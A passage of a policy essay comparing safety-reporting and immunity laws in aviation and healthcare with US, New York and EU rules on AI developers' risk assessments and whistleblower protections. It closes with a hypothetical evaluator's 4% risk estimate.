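Controllers filed 15 reports in the year before the change and 980 in the year after, according to GAIN Working Group E, an aviation safety group. Most of the new reports concerned kinds of events that controllers had not reported before. Reports of lost separation, which they had already been filing, rose from 15 to between 40 and 50. That roughly threefold rise is a fairer measure of how much more willing controllers became to admit a serious event.

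Immunity doesn't fully explain that rise either, because the duty to report began at the same time. The controllers' employer also wrote to each of them, ran a long briefing campaign, and set up a department of investigators and recording specialists who shared their findings with the people who filed reports. Staying silent also became riskier for controllers, because pilots now had to report the same events, and a controller whose mistake a pilot had reported kept immunity only by reporting it too.

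The drop after 1997 is better evidence that disclosure discourages reports, since Christensen mentions no new duty or campaign that year. The Danish government told an international conference in *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System* (2003) that reports of flight incidents had since risen by more than 75%. If those reports had also halved by 1998, and the government measured the rise from that low point, an increase of 75% would have returned them to only 88% of their 1996 level. The new law may therefore have mostly restored the reporting that disclosure had discouraged.

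Many of the reports described aircraft that had entered a runway without permission or nearly done so, and in autumn 2002 the authority began a campaign against such incursions. Private pilots had 23 incursions that year, 52 in 2003 and 9 in 2006. Christensen found that the problem was mostly confined to leisure flying at one airport with a complicated layout. That makes a real improvement plausible, but if the counts came from pilots' own reports, some of the rise and fall could reflect changes in reporting.

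### Protected reports in the United States and Europe

The US Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976, after an airliner hit high ground on its approach to Washington in December 1974 and killed 92 people. Another airline's crew had made the same mistake weeks earlier and narrowly avoided a crash, but their airline warned only its own pilots. NASA runs the system because the agency has no power to punish pilots, and it removes names from the reports before sharing them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) normally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, but not if it involved a crime or an accident.

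The system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but aircraft, training and collision warnings have also improved, so the number of reports does not show how much the system contributed. Fear of punishment also persisted in parts of American aviation. In 2007 an official of the air traffic controllers' union told the magazine AeroSafety World that the FAA's traffic organisation had "a blame and punishment culture". The FAA's deputy administrator said it had a very strong safety culture.

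The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 goes further by keeping documents out of court. A US hospital can send its analyses of errors and near misses to a specialist body called a patient safety organization. The analyses become privileged, with narrow exceptions, and the hospital may not punish an employee for reporting in good faith. Lawyers can still obtain patients' medical records. The evidence about the Act's effects is much weaker than the evidence from Denmark, because many hospitals collected reports before 2005, participation is voluntary, and there is no national count for comparing candour before and after the change.

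European law now protects people who report aviation safety events in every EU country. A European Commission review five years after the current regulation took effect credits it with increasing the number and completeness of reports, but describes difficulties in applying the "just culture" that Haddon-Cave also recommended. In the British version of the regulation, *Article 16 Protection of the information source* forbids employers to penalise staff or contractors who report an event "or are mentioned" in a report, except in cases such as wilful misconduct. This also protects a colleague who made the reported mistake.

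### What protection costs

When a report becomes privileged, an injured patient may lose the best evidence of what the hospital knew. The patient can still use the medical record to prove that a nurse gave the wrong dose, but may be unable to use the hospital's analysis noting that the same pump had failed five times. In Denmark the public lost access to individual reports and received anonymised summaries instead.

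Denmark gave up fairly little by keeping reports confidential, because its system covers events that did not end in an accident, and few grieving families wanted those reports for a lawsuit. A risk estimate for an AI model would be most valuable to outsiders after people had died, when a legislature would find it hardest to defend keeping the estimate secret.

A failure to report can also be harder to detect in AI review than in aviation, and a duty to report works badly when nobody can detect a breach. A near miss leaves radar tracks, voice recordings and a second witness in the other aircraft, so an investigator can often discover that a controller failed to report it. But if an AI reviewer privately believes that a model has a 3% chance of causing serious harm and writes "low", there may be no evidence of that belief.

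Immunity is also better suited to protecting people who admit mistakes than people who forecast risks. The Danish controllers were admitting mistakes for which they could have lost their licences. A reviewer who records a 3% risk has broken no rule, and mostly needs protection from colleagues who wanted a different answer. The Danish results support the general claim that people record more when they have less to fear, but they are not a basis for estimating how much a similar law would change AI risk assessments.

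### Current AI laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, and the results, when they release a frontier model. They must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. New York's RAISE Act, rewritten by the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has nearly the same requirements. The governor signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

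The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Developers who sign the code's safety chapter promise to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) | EU (code and AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | In force from January 2027 | Code in use; fines possible since August 2026 |
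| Written assessment | Public summary at release; confidential summaries for internal use | Same | Report to the EU's AI Office |
| Number required? | No | No | No; the probability estimate may be in words |
| Who is liable for a false statement? | Developer, up to $1 million per violation | Developer, up to $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Developer, up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
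| Good-faith defence | Yes, if the statement was also reasonable | Same | No separate defence, but a fine requires intent or negligence |
| Staff protected from retaliation | Employees who assess or manage critical safety risks | No clause in the Act | Workers, including contractors, who report breaches of the AI Act |

None of these laws would require Anthropic to replace "low" with a percentage. Both states define a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Neither state sets a probability at which a risk becomes "material", so a developer could regard a 0.5% chance as too small to count, and a court would have no figure to compare it with.

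The two states forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempt a statement made "in good faith" that was "reasonable under the circumstances". The exemption is a form of process accountability. A company that honestly called a risk "low" without examining it would have trouble showing that the statement was reasonable, while a company that kept its test results and reasoning could defend the same statement even after a disaster.

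Commenters on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disagreed about whether the ban would lead companies to say less about catastrophic risk. One pointed out that companies already had reasons to avoid the subject, and another replied that the ban could still give them more. A third thought the ban was beneficial if companies also had to give enough detail. The law only weakly meets that important condition, because it requires summaries without specifying how detailed they must be.

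The maximum fine is also small, at $1 million per violation. That is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, since the law defines a large developer as one with revenue above $500 million. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, late changes to the bill cut the maximum fine from $10 million, added the good-faith exemption, made assessments of internal use confidential and removed contractors from the protections for staff. The headline of Winshell (2025), *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, is harshly critical of the result.

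SB 53 does protect the employees it covers, so "illusion" is too strong a word in their case. They can report a danger to a manager, the state's attorney general or a federal authority. If they lose their jobs and show that the report contributed, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. When judges decide whether to block a dismissal temporarily, they must consider whether it would deter colleagues from reporting. Large developers must also let these employees report dangers anonymously, give them monthly updates and inform directors every quarter. Anthropic had promised an internal reporting channel voluntarily, but the law now requires the parts that overlap with these duties.

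In California, employees outside safety work have only the state's general protection for reporting violations of the law. New York's general employment law is broader because it also covers reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. That partly makes up for the lack of a whistleblower clause in the RAISE Act.

### Proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If that liability did not depend on what the developer knew, leaving a warning out of the record would no longer help the developer avoid paying compensation. The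 developer might still want to leave it out for other reasons, such as avoiding punitive damages or bad publicity.

The bill's sponsors have so far released an outline and a discussion draft. The bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties for violations, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

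A separate proposal, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect staff who warn of a "substantial and specific" threat to national security or to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law and the danger falls short of California's threshold of 50 casualties. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), which supports the bill, describes it as the strongest federal proposal for AI staff. In June 2026, Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons offered a similar text, extended to cover contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

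SB 53 would protect an employee who wrote "4%" but not a contracted auditor who wrote the same thing. This difference may soon matter more. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body, the SI Force, has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

### An evaluator writes "4%"

Suppose an evaluator at a large California developer writes to her manager that a model has a "4% chance of catastrophic misuse", meaning that someone will use it to make a biological weapon. An executive approves the release, and the company's public report calls the risk "low". Six months later, an attacker uses the model to make such a weapon and kills 60 people.

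The evaluator owes no fine under SB 53, because the ban on misleading statements applies to developers. The law protects her job if she had reasonable cause to believe that her memo disclosed a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. A 4% chance of at least 51 casualties means more than two expected casualties, which many would call substantial. But the company could argue that a percentage alone was not specific. The law would protect her more clearly if she had also described the weapon, the test results and the missing safeguard.

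SB 53's protection also depends on whom the employee told. It covers reports to her manager but not to an outside evaluator such as METR, so it would not clearly have covered the conversations at issue in the OpenAI dismissals.

The victims' families cannot sue under SB 53, since only the attorney general can enforce its penalties. They can still sue for wrongful death and obtain the memo through discovery. SB 53 exempts confidential reports held by the state from public records requests, but that exemption does not let a company withhold its own files from a court. The evaluator might have to testify about how she arrived at 4%, and her name could appear in the news.

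The memo hurts the company and the executive because it helps to prove that the company knew of the danger and makes it harder to argue that calling the risk "low" was reasonable. The executive could answer that five other evaluators had estimated 0.5% and explain why their evidence was better. Without a record of that reasoning, the company may wish that the evaluator had never written the memo. SB 53 limits how the company can retaliate against her, but does not require it to ask the next evaluator for a numerical estimate.

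The outcome would differ under other rules:

| Law | The evaluator's job | The memo in the families' lawsuit | Maximum fine if "low" was misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Protected if the danger was specific and substantial | Available | $1 million |
| New York, from 2027 | Protected only by general employment law | Available | $1 million for a first violation |
| EU | Protected if she reported a suspected breach of the AI Act | A court may order the company to produce it | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million |
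| A US law for AI modelled on the Patient Safety Act | Protected if she reported in good faith | Privileged | Depends on other laws |

In the EU, a forecast may not count as a report of a breach, so the evaluator's position would be stronger if she wrote that the company was about to release the model without the safeguards that the AI Act required. The EU abandoned a planned directive on AI liability in 2025, so the families would rely on national law and general product liability rules. New versions of the product liability rules apply to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. They cover software and let injured people ask a court to order disclosure of evidence.

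### Requiring a record

In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that AI developers should thoroughly document their risk decisions, including the trade-offs they made and why. They think this would lower the legal exposure of careful companies, and cite research in which judges, lawyers and insurers said that good records of governance could reduce a nuclear operator's liability. They also want a future version of the US government's voluntary AI risk framework to warn against "strategic overlooking", which means avoiding uncomfortable knowledge while following formal procedures. The term comes from research on Japanese nuclear regulation before the Fukushima disaster.

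One legal argument for expecting AI developers to estimate risks draws on a 1932 case about a tugboat that lost its cargo after setting out without a working radio receiver. Most tugs didn't have one, but the court held that a common practice could still be unreasonable when a cheap precaution would have prevented an expensive loss. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could not excuse a missing risk estimate just because other developers also omit it. However, victims would have to show that the omission contributed to the harm, which is harder than showing that a tug without a radio missed a storm warning.

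The main objection is that a required document can be useless. The Nimrod safety case was mandatory, and the people who approved it had not properly read the work behind it. Recording trade-offs may also increase liability, as it did with Viscusi's mock jurors, so Kierans and colleagues may be wrong about juries even if they are right about judges and insurers.

Kierans and colleagues suggest capping companies' liability as a reward for rigorous documentation. Their model is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits what US nuclear operators can owe after an accident. The cap would give companies a stronger reason to keep good records, but Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that it would not limit the damage. If the cap were $10 billion and an AI disaster cost $100 billion, victims or taxpayers would bear the other $90 billion.

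### Sheltering candid assessments

Congress could instead make risk assessments privileged, as it did for hospitals' analyses of errors. Reviewers could then write down a risk estimate such as "4%" without expecting a lawyer to quote it in court. The privilege would need to be set by statute to be dependable, because courts judge ordinary claims of privilege document by document, as Google and Meta have found.

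The main objection to making risk warnings privileged follows from Casper's argument that legal discovery pushes companies to fix the dangers they know about. With the privilege, a company could read an estimate of a 4% risk, release the model and withhold the figure from families who sue. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by protecting the estimate but not the test results behind it. Families could then hire their own expert to calculate the risk, but they would still struggle to prove that the company had believed the risk was that high.

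A narrower law would protect the evaluator from dismissal and publicity while still letting the families use her estimate as evidence. A court could admit her 4% estimate against the company but withhold her name from the public, and the company could not punish her for writing it. This would do little about the company's wish to have no such record, so managers could still design a form with no space for a probability. The Danish law dealt with both problems by combining protection with a duty to report. An equivalent for AI would require each evaluator to record a probability before release, with wide ranges allowed.
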